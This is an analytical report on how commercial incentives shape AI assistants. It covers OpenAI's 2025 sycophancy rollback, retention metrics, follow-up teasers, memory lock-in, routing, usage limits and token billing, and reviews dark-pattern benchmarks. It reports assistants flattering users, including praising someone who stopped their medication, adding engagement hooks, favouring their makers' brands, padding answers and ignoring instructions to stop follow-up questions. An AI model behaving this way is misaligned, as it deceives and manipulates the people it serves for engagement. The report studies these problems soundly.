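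The public reacted very differently from the test group. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The reactions may have differed because people in an A/B test see only their own conversations, while after the launch they could compare screenshots and notice that ChatGPT was calling everyone a genius. But the people who complained online were not a representative sample. OpenAI says it acted on early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but neither account reports whether return visits had fallen by then.

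### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

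People kept using GG in the months that followed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how common the problem was, or how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account a few days later promised more specific changes:

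- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has at least partly kept some of these promises. In August 2025 it said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It described GPT-5, released that month, as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. An entry from 28 May in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announces a small style change that made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points, the kind of subtle update that OpenAI had failed to announce in April 2025. The entry lists improvements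 and a discontinued feature, but no known limitations of the new style. In August 2026 OpenAI also revised the Model Spec's guidance on handling false or unsupported premises, which is directly relevant to sycophancy.

There is less evidence about the promise to block launches. None of these statements mentions a launch that OpenAI stopped because of a model's personality. The Wall Street Journal article that Low reproduces reports that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to improve it, but does not say that sycophancy was the concern. The teasers that ChatGPT users later complained about suggest that some engagement habits still reached users, although the teasers apparently came from a system prompt rather than a new model.

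The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also used the label "Code Orange" that spring for its response to the sycophancy crisis, according to the Journal.

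A target for daily users gives teams a reason to favour versions that raise daily use when they read A/B tests. It is not a training objective, though, and the employees' account does not show that anyone tuned a model to meet it. A version that raised daily use by 1% would get OpenAI a fifth of the way to its 5% goal, while a tester's feeling that something was off would not count towards it. Whether OpenAI reached the 5% is not public. It missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to the report relayed by Bloomberg Law. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* still presents record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of the company's success.

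### Do people return because the assistant is useful?

*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) answers the charge that the company optimises for return visits. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It says it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because a return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that people ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

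Usefulness may well correlate with return visits more strongly than flattery does. Rival assistants are easy to switch to and often free, so someone who got a useless answer has little reason to come back. But the selection formula applies to each trait separately. If the correlation is 0.6 for usefulness and 0.4 for flattery, picking the candidate with the highest return rate out of ten raises usefulness by about 0.9 standard deviations and flattery by about 0.6. OpenAI can therefore be right that most people return because the assistant is useful, and still release increasingly sycophantic models.

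If the four employees are right, HH is a counterexample to treating returns as proof of quality, because it brought more people back each day and OpenAI itself concluded that it was a worse product. GPT-5 is a partial example of the reverse. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, yet Turley told staff that it was not connecting with users. A return visit is also weak evidence of quality in theory. In the model of impulsive and considered choice discussed earlier, it shows only that the benefit was above zero.

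OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies that give some idea of who returns most. For the first, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud, with power users, who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or practical, but a small group of power users had emotional conversations very often.

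The team also surveyed 4,076 people. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. These findings are correlations, and people chose whether to answer the survey.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in detail. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

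*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, reports that people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for their starting levels. This result attracted the most attention, but it is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may use ChatGPT more. The paper says explicitly that the link with extended use is not causal.

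Random assignment supports the conclusion that voice led people to use the assistant more than text did. Average use was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, compared with 4.4 for text. So a change in how the assistant communicates can increase use without making it more capable. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the other versions, which counts against the idea that every engaging design is harmful. The well-being comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, which the assigned version had affected.

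Neither study tests OpenAI's defence directly. The researchers told people in the trial to come back every day, so it cannot show why people return by choice. The correlations still matter for judging the metric, because a count of return visits records dependent people's visits as successes, whether ChatGPT made them dependent or they sought it out because they already were.

Such people would also barely affect the result of a release test. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 150. If a new version made all of them return seven days a week instead of four, the group's average would rise by less than 0.005 days. Selecting versions for retention therefore mostly favours what ordinary users like, and harm to a small group can grow without affecting the result.

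The end of GPT-4o showed how strong some people's attachment was. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Times reported hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, which would make the number several times larger. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only paying users could get it and they had to select it themselves.

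Some of these users tried to rebuild the model at home using OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o was still available. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the chatbot could resemble losing a friend, but that socially isolated people might benefit from practising their social skills with a chatbot. Others wanted GPT-4o for more practical reasons, and OpenAI says that some subscribers needed time to move creative work to a newer model.

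The protests are strong evidence that warmth alone can keep some people coming back, since the protesters wanted GPT-4o even when OpenAI offered them a more capable model. That doesn't mean they were wrong to want it. OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Probably little of it came from people who had left ChatGPT because of its flattery.

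## How product defaults steer users

A product default is a setting or behaviour that applies unless the user changes it. After a company chooses which version of an assistant to release, it still has to decide how much the assistant remembers, which model answers each question and what free users get.

Few people change default settings. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, generally had to pick one themselves. GPT-5 then introduced a router that picks for them. Sam Altman said soon afterwards that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The models had changed too, so the router may not explain the whole rise. But hardly any free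 users had been choosing a reasoning model, and many didn't know there was a choice.

A default can stay in place even if most people dislike it. Suppose 60% of users would rather not have a feature that is on by default, but only 5% ever open the settings. The feature stays on for at least 95% of all users, and a team that looks only at how many people switched it off will conclude that hardly anyone minds.

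### Closing questions and teasers

Closing offers may raise engagement, but they can also be useful. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, one user accepted that these offers may help beginners who don't know what to type next, but found that they made conversations feel contrived.

The TechRadar writer who asked about heart valves accepted ChatGPT's offer of more, spent half an hour reading about celebrities who had had the operation, and regretted it. He found a switch for follow-up suggestions in the mobile app but none on the web, so there he wrote an instruction telling ChatGPT to stop, which reduced the offers but didn't end them. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that the setting that seemed to control follow-ups did not stop closing questions, and neither did the instruction "Do not ask follow-up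 questions". A blunter instruction finally worked, which was never to end a response with a question. Even the few users who look for a way to turn off these prompts may therefore not find one.

ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026 went further than plain offers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without naming it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) had introduced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model on 3 March and promised smoother conversation based on user feedback. TechRound reported that by mid-March OpenAI had released an update to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing".

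OpenAI has announced improvements of this kind several times. It described GPT-5 as subtler in its follow-ups than GPT-4o, and in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) it promised that the model, which became ChatGPT's default on 5 May, would ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI gave no figures for either claim, and the complaints have continued. In *Serious Report*, a user who plans lessons with ChatGPT wrote that GPT-5.6 suggested next steps after almost every stage of the work, even after the user repeatedly rewrote the instructions telling it not to.

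These individual complaints can't show whether closing questions have become rarer overall. OpenAI evidently treats asking too many as a fault once people object. But the problem keeps coming back, which suggests that something in training or product testing favours it, though only OpenAI has the data to find out what.

### Personality and warmth

An assistant's default tone can affect satisfaction ratings and retention. People may reasonably prefer a friendly assistant, but friendliness is hard for a company to separate from flattery. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. It acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction.

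About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reported that Altman predicted most users would like it better, but said the real solution was to let people customise ChatGPT's style. BGR's writer had preferred the colder version. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, but users had to switch them on. If people change their personality settings as rarely as they used to change models, nearly everyone gets the default tone.

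In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models behave by default. They wrote a design code with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, then checked the models' replies for nine behaviours the code rules out, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult can override the code, for example by asking for role-play. The 969 test messages came from real ChatGPT conversations, a third of them word for word and the rest rewritten by other models.

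xAI's Grok-4.7 broke the code in 13.8% of the checks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. The open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Everyday rates must be much lower, because the team kept only messages that had already led older models to break the code. The totals also combine all nine behaviours, so they don't show how often a model uses hooks.

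Grok went from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, so a developer can evidently change these habits quickly. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the test messages were public, but they also did best on longer conversations that the team had kept private. Extra reasoning made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the code in about 31% of the checks with or without it.

Warmth may matter most to people who use an assistant for emotional support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used one this way at least once a week, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They valued an assistant that was cheap, always available and nonjudgmental, and several could not afford therapy. Some also said that they became dependent on it or that it confirmed only their own side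 of an argument. The researchers blame these problems on defaults such as automatic validation and the lack of a natural stopping point. They also cite earlier work in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed they were vulnerable.

Interviews with existing users can show how such reliance develops but not how common it is. The paper's claim that companies optimise these features for engagement is an argument about incentives, and the interviews do not test it.

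### Memory

GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on a user's past chats, uploaded files and, if connected, Gmail. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a new tea place to try. The previous model lists shops in San Francisco, while the new one suggests places similar in style to the tea house the user already visits.

Memory also makes it harder to leave. Let q be the quality of the current assistant without memory, q′ the quality of a rival, and m the value of what the current one has learned about the user. The user stays as long as

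q + m > q′

When an assistant remembers a user, a rival has to be better by more than the value of those memories to win that user over, and their value tends to grow with use. Memory therefore both benefits users and locks them in, so higher retention after a memory upgrade would not show whether the company wanted to help users or to keep them from leaving. Letting users take their memories to a competitor would separate the two effects, because they would keep the benefit without being tied to one company.

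Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* suggests that the change could make people rely on ChatGPT more. That is plausible, but OpenAI's announcement gave precise figures for accuracy and none for reliance or retention. OpenAI also added a list of "memory sources" that shows users what information shaped a personalised answer and lets them delete or correct that information, though it warns that the list may omit some chats the model consulted. People can also use temporary chats, which neither use nor update memory, but they have to remember to do so each time.

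A company can also use stored personal information to target advertisements. Suppose a message costs one cent to answer and brings in two cents of advertising revenue. If targeting raises that revenue to three cents, the profit per message doubles. In return, users might get more relevant advertisements and a more generous free plan. OpenAI presented the new personalisation as a way to improve answers and did not mention advertising, so the announcement is not evidence of an advertising motive. The important defaults for users are whether the advertising system can draw on the same memories and whether deleting a memory also removes it from any advertising profile.

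### Messages nobody asked for

An assistant that can send notifications can prompt users to come back. A message about an unfinished task may be welcome, and it may also turn an inactive user into a daily active one. Social media companies have used notifications this way for years, and Meta's settlement with the US states restricts these notifications.

In 2025, however, OpenAI also began showing unprompted reminders to take a break during long sessions, 9to5Mac reported. These do little harm to OpenAI's own measure of success, which counts return visits rather than session length. OpenAI also saves computing power when free or flat-fee users take a break. The reminders may still be sincere, but they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up something it values.

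There is much less evidence on notifications than on closing questions. In their design code, Huang and colleagues tell companies to avoid excessive notifications and to support time limits, but their benchmark scores only individual replies, so it cannot test either. A company could test notifications most directly by withholding them from randomly chosen users, then comparing those users with the rest on how often they return and whether they feel they got what they needed.

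### Routing between models

GPT-5's router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI says the choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

Cost is not on that list, but it could easily enter. A router could choose the model m with the highest value of

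q(m, x) − λ · c(m)

where q is the predicted chance that model m satisfies the user on question x, c is the cost of its answer, and λ is the weight the company puts on cost. Suppose a fast answer costs one cent and a reasoned one ten cents:

| Question | Fast model, q | Reasoning model, q | Choice if λ = 0 | Choice if λ = 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.80 | 0.88 | Reasoning | Fast (0.79 against 0.78) |
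| Hard | 0.40 | 0.70 | Reasoning | Reasoning (0.60 against 0.39) |

A small weight on cost in the router's formula would change only borderline cases, where users are least likely to notice. OpenAI has not published the formula, so whether it includes such a weight is unknown. One public rule does limit cost by switching users to a smaller "mini" version of each model when they reach their usage limit.

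The router could also come to favour cheap models without any cost term, because users dislike waiting for slower ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) used delays caused by congestion to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer's content. On a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. In a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT responses, users were also less likely to continue after slow replies.

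Waiting had no detectable effect on which answer visitors voted for, but how the answer appeared on the screen had a large effect. The site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incorrect. A router trained on users' preferences could therefore treat an effect of delivery as a difference in quality.

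In December 2025, four months after launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the $5 Go plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose a reasoning model. The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, gives several possible reasons. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had also sent far more questions to expensive models.

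All three reasons favour the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered most. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits the cost explanation, but these customers had also used reasoning models more often when they had to choose them by hand. The change also had a safety drawback, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

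Outsiders have struggled to work out what the router does. After GPT-5 launched, some users suspected OpenAI of deceiving them, and the company said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes split one query between models, but that he couldn't confirm it.

### Usage limits and paid features

When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI described free and paid access as differing mainly in how much people could use the model. OpenAI switched free users to the mini model when they reached their limit, while Plus subscribers had a much higher limit and Pro subscribers had no limit.

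A limit reduces the cost of free users and gives the keenest ones a reason to pay. Take a free user who wants to send 300 messages a month at a cost of one cent each, and who would contribute $17 a month after upgrading, as in the earlier subscription example. If L is the monthly limit and u the chance of upgrading, the user's expected contribution is

17u − 0.01 · L · (1 − u)

With invented but plausible upgrade rates, this gives:

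| Monthly limit | Chance of upgrading | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 300 messages | 1% | −$2.80 |
| 100 messages | 3% | −$0.46 |
| 40 messages | 5% | +$0.47 |

The table leaves out people who give up on the product, and the risk of losing them stops a company from tightening the limit indefinitely. If the product carries advertising, each blocked message also loses income. Switching people to a smaller model keeps them in the product at a lower cost, but they may get worse answers just when they are using the assistant most.

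Plans also differ in their features. GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer, was available only on the more expensive plans. Outside experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5's ordinary reasoning model 68% of the time. Plus and Pro subscribers got the improved memory in May 2026, and free users got it from June with fewer past chats to draw on. After GPT-4o's return, access to it started at $20 a month, VentureBeat reported. Companion apps such as Replika and Nomi also sell longer memories to subscribers, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, so users attached to a particular character must pay for it to remember more about them.

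Charging for features that cost more to run, such as long reasoning, is ordinary business. Features that a company holds back mainly to make the free version less attractive are harder to judge. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each feature costs to provide, which companies rarely publish.

Upgrade prompts are even less well documented. A notice that a better model is available can help someone whose question needs one. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5 does not show what users see when they reach a limit, or report how many then pay. Without comparing different wordings and timings, one can't tell whether the prompts reach the people who would benefit or only those who are most frustrated.

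### Do assistants recommend their makers' products?

An assistant might also recommend its maker's products over a rival's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports word-association tests in which models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. Word association is quite different from product advice, but the results suggest a bias that could affect such advice.

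Such a bias need not come from a commercial decision. Models also rate their own writing above that of other models, and one explanation is that it looks familiar. Familiarity can strongly affect recommendations too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, where one brand was real and nine were invented. An unbiased model would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials, although their developers presumably had no stake in skincare brands such as CeraVe.

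An assistant that recommends ChatGPT may therefore just be recommending the best-known name. A fairer measure compares it with its competitors:

self-preference = P(A's model recommends A's product) − P(other companies' models recommend A's product)

If ChatGPT recommended itself in 60% of cases, and Claude and Gemini recommended ChatGPT in 55%, only the gap of five percentage points would need an explanation beyond ChatGPT's general reputation. Even that gap might exist because a company's own documentation features more heavily in its model's training data. To show commercial influence, a researcher would also have to check whether the gap grew after the company trained the model on upgrades or sales.

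*Incumbent Advantage* is an extreme case because it uses invented brands, and a shopper might also be wary of nine names that nobody has heard of. ChatGPT's main rivals are all famous, so familiarity probably explains less of the difference between them and ChatGPT than of the difference between CeraVe and a made-up cream.

### Billing by the token

Under metered pricing, the provider counts the tokens it bills for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

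The provider's profit from an answer is

U = r₀ · (tokens reported) − c₀ · (tokens generated) − (cost of misreporting)

where r₀ is the price of a token and c₀ the cost of generating one. Splitting tokens on the bill adds to the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Competition may make matters worse, since a dishonest company can advertise a lower price per token and make up the difference by reporting more of them.

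Publishing the probability of each token would help customers spot implausible splits. Many models choose only from the most likely next tokens, whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold p, so a token outside that set would expose the provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. But a dishonest provider can still overcharge with a shorter split. The researchers' simple method splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. It overcharged by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90 with a small Llama model set to give unusually varied answers.

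One proposal is to charge by the character instead of by the token, since the number of characters is the same however the provider splits the text. At an average of four characters per token, a price of $10 per million tokens would become $2.50 per million characters. The provider's margin would then vary from answer to answer, but its average could stay the same.

Charging by the character would still reward providers for longer answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could lengthen a model's answers. All five substantially increased the billable output while leaving the answers about as useful for the task, so a customer who checked only their quality might not notice the increase.

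Both papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but not that any company does it. There is some evidence of pressure in the other direction. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed its predecessor o3 while using 50–80% fewer output tokens, even though it sells API access by the token. Customers can judge whether the bill matches the work done only if they know how long the task should have taken.

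## Dark patterns in conversation

A dark pattern is a design that benefits the provider by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010 and began collecting examples on a website. In "sneak into basket", a shop adds an item to the order and leaves the customer to notice and remove it. In a "roach motel", it is easy to sign up but hard to cancel. "Forced continuity" turns a free trial into a paid subscription without a clear warning.

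In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on roughly 11% of them. Many were countdown timers or warnings that stock was running out. They also found 22 companies that sold such features ready-made to shops.

The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz then measured how well these designs work by offering American adults a dubious identity-protection plan. When people had a plain choice between accepting and declining, about 11% signed up. A mild dark pattern, which labelled acceptance as recommended and made people give a reason for refusing, raised this to about 26%. An aggressive version with several more screens of obstacles raised it to 42% but, unlike the mild one, made people angry. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that less educated people were more susceptible to the subtle designs.

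### Does a dark pattern need intent?

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns by the designers' intent. Their definition covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. A definition based on intent suits websites, because a misleading button has to be designed by someone.

Shi and colleagues propose defining dark patterns in chatbots by their effect. Their definition covers any manipulative or deceptive way of interacting, "whether intentional or emergent", that steers users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. It does not require intent because it is often unclear whether anyone designed a model to behave as it does.

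An assistant may tell a user that a weak business plan is brilliant. This habit is a by-product of preference training, and nobody at the company wrote the answer or asked for flattery. Under the intent-based definition, it is not a dark pattern, since no designer knew about it, but the same answer can become one once designers know. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have begun as an accident, but by employees' accounts some testers had warned about it before the launch. Whether OpenAI flattered its users "knowingly" depends on whether the testers' knowledge counts or only that of the people who approved the release.

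The effect-based definition requires comparing what users did with what they would have done after a more candid answer. Suppose 1,000 people with weak plans get a flattering answer and 1,000 similar people get a candid one. If 300 of the first group and 200 of the second then buy a more expensive subscription to work on their plans, flattery caused about 100 purchases and is a dark pattern under this definition, whatever anyone intended. But the comparison doesn't show which buyers it swayed, and a flattering answer that doesn't change what the user does doesn't qualify. The definition therefore works better for an assistant's habit, measured over many users, than for a single reply.

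It could also cover too much, because candid answers change people's decisions too. Shi and colleagues narrow it by requiring that the behaviour predictably steer users away from their "stated or reasonably inferred interests". This excludes candid answers, but someone has to judge what a user's interests are. Some participants in their study preferred the manipulative replies, which they found comforting, convenient or entertaining.

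The effect-based definition is more useful for studying commercial incentives because they can shape an assistant without anyone intending the result. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame.

### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the first large attempt to count dark patterns in language models' answers. They wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results by hand. They then gave the 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged all 9,240 answers.

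| Category | What the prompts do | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Ask for a grammar check of an opinion, to see if its meaning changes | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Ask for friendship and emotional support | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Ask for harmful content | 55% | 15% to 86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Ask about the model's feelings, values or personality | 35% | 1% to 76% |
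| Brand bias | Ask which chatbots or AI companies are best | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| Sycophancy | Ask the model to agree with a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience | 13% | 1% to 32% |

The average over all categories was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. The prompts were written to elicit dark patterns, so these figures don't show how common such patterns are in ordinary use. The average also includes behaviour with no obvious commercial value, such as toning down an opinion the model was asked to proofread or writing an essay in favour of starvation diets.

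Brand bias is the dark pattern most clearly linked to a company's income. GPT-4 showed it in 64% of answers and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a benchmark of outputs can't show what the developers intended. OpenAI was also far better known than Mistral, which could explain some of the gap, because models tend to recommend famous names regardless of who developed the model.

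The retention score is the most relevant to return visits and the hardest to interpret. In one example, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and asks the chatbot for encouraging words because "i could really use a friend right now". The judges decide whether the answer tries to foster a sense of friendship that might lead to more use, a description that almost any warm reply could meet. In *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, Paleka doubts that this score is a good proxy for whether a model is trying to keep the user, and says that no existing test measures that adequately. The prompts support this criticism because none involves a user who is about to leave, already has a complete answer or would be better off with a competitor's product, the situations in which an attempt to retain someone would be easiest to recognise.

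The model judges are another weakness. Kran and colleagues compared them with three people who labelled 1,680 of the answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful content and between 0.44 and 0.49 for brand bias, while for sycophancy it ranged from 0.27 with Gemini as the judge to 0.73 with GPT-4o. Gemini was also more lenient than the other two judges about brand bias in Google's own models. A second chart in the paper's appendix, apparently based on a different set of judgements, puts GPT-4's retention rate at 27% instead of 65%. The rankings of models may stay the same despite such differences, but the percentages themselves mean little.

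### Later benchmarks

In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) expanded the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. One new category covers exploiting a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. They tested nearly 40 models, none newer than 2025, and decided each case by a majority vote of three model judges.

The average rate on DarkBench+ was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English, well below DarkBench's 48%. This doesn't mean models improved, because the prompts, categories and judging method all changed. GPT-4o's retention rate was 84% on DarkBench but only 36% on DarkBench+ in English. Retention still had the highest average of the original categories, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the lowest overall rate, at 12% in English, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B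 had the highest, at 44%. So developers evidently have a good deal of control over these behaviors, even if it's unclear exactly what the scores measure.

Both benchmarks score a single answer, but a model may encourage dependence only gradually over a conversation. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated six-turn conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour, such as whether a model encourages excessive engagement. For each measure they wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran every version on ten leading models, producing 48,540 conversations. Another model played the user and tried to make the assistant fail, for example by pressing it to make a personal decision for the user.

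The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In a sample of conversations, the expert majority agreed with the model judge 83.3% of the time. The results are for 2026 models, but they cover well-being in general, including physical health, learning and legal advice, so a low score is weak evidence of commercial influence. Huang and colleagues' *EUDAIMONIA* comes closer to measuring that influence because it checks for engagement hooks.

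### Do people notice?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. Benchmarks with simulated users can't establish whether that happens, so studies of real people are also needed.

Shi and colleagues coded 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and combined them with earlier research to identify 11 dark patterns. They sorted these into five groups according to what the pattern affects:

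- Engagement: padding out a conversation, excessive flattery, and simulated emotional or sexual intimacy.
- Beliefs: agreeing with whatever the user says, and steering the user towards an ideology.
- Privacy: unprompted personal questions, and building a profile of the user from the conversation.
- Decisions: favouring a brand, and posing as an authority such as a doctor.
- Transparency: hiding where information came from, and hiding or inventing the reasoning behind an answer.

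They then interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 and, for each pattern, showed them a manipulative and a neutral answer to the same request. In the brand example, a user asks what colour of light helps with sleep and gets a list of night lights with prices. Thirty-one participants recognised this as manipulative, and the same number recognised simulated intimacy, but only 19 recognised padding and 17 flattery. In the example of excessive agreement, the chatbot congratulates a user who has stopped taking their medication, and one participant called its reply "heart-warming".

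The patterns that people missed most often include the two that most resemble ordinary politeness and thoroughness. Training and release tests could also most easily favour these two by accident. People probably recognise manipulation less often in everyday use than in the study, where interviewers put a neutral answer beside each manipulative one and asked whether anything felt manipulative. However, the sample was small, young and mostly students.

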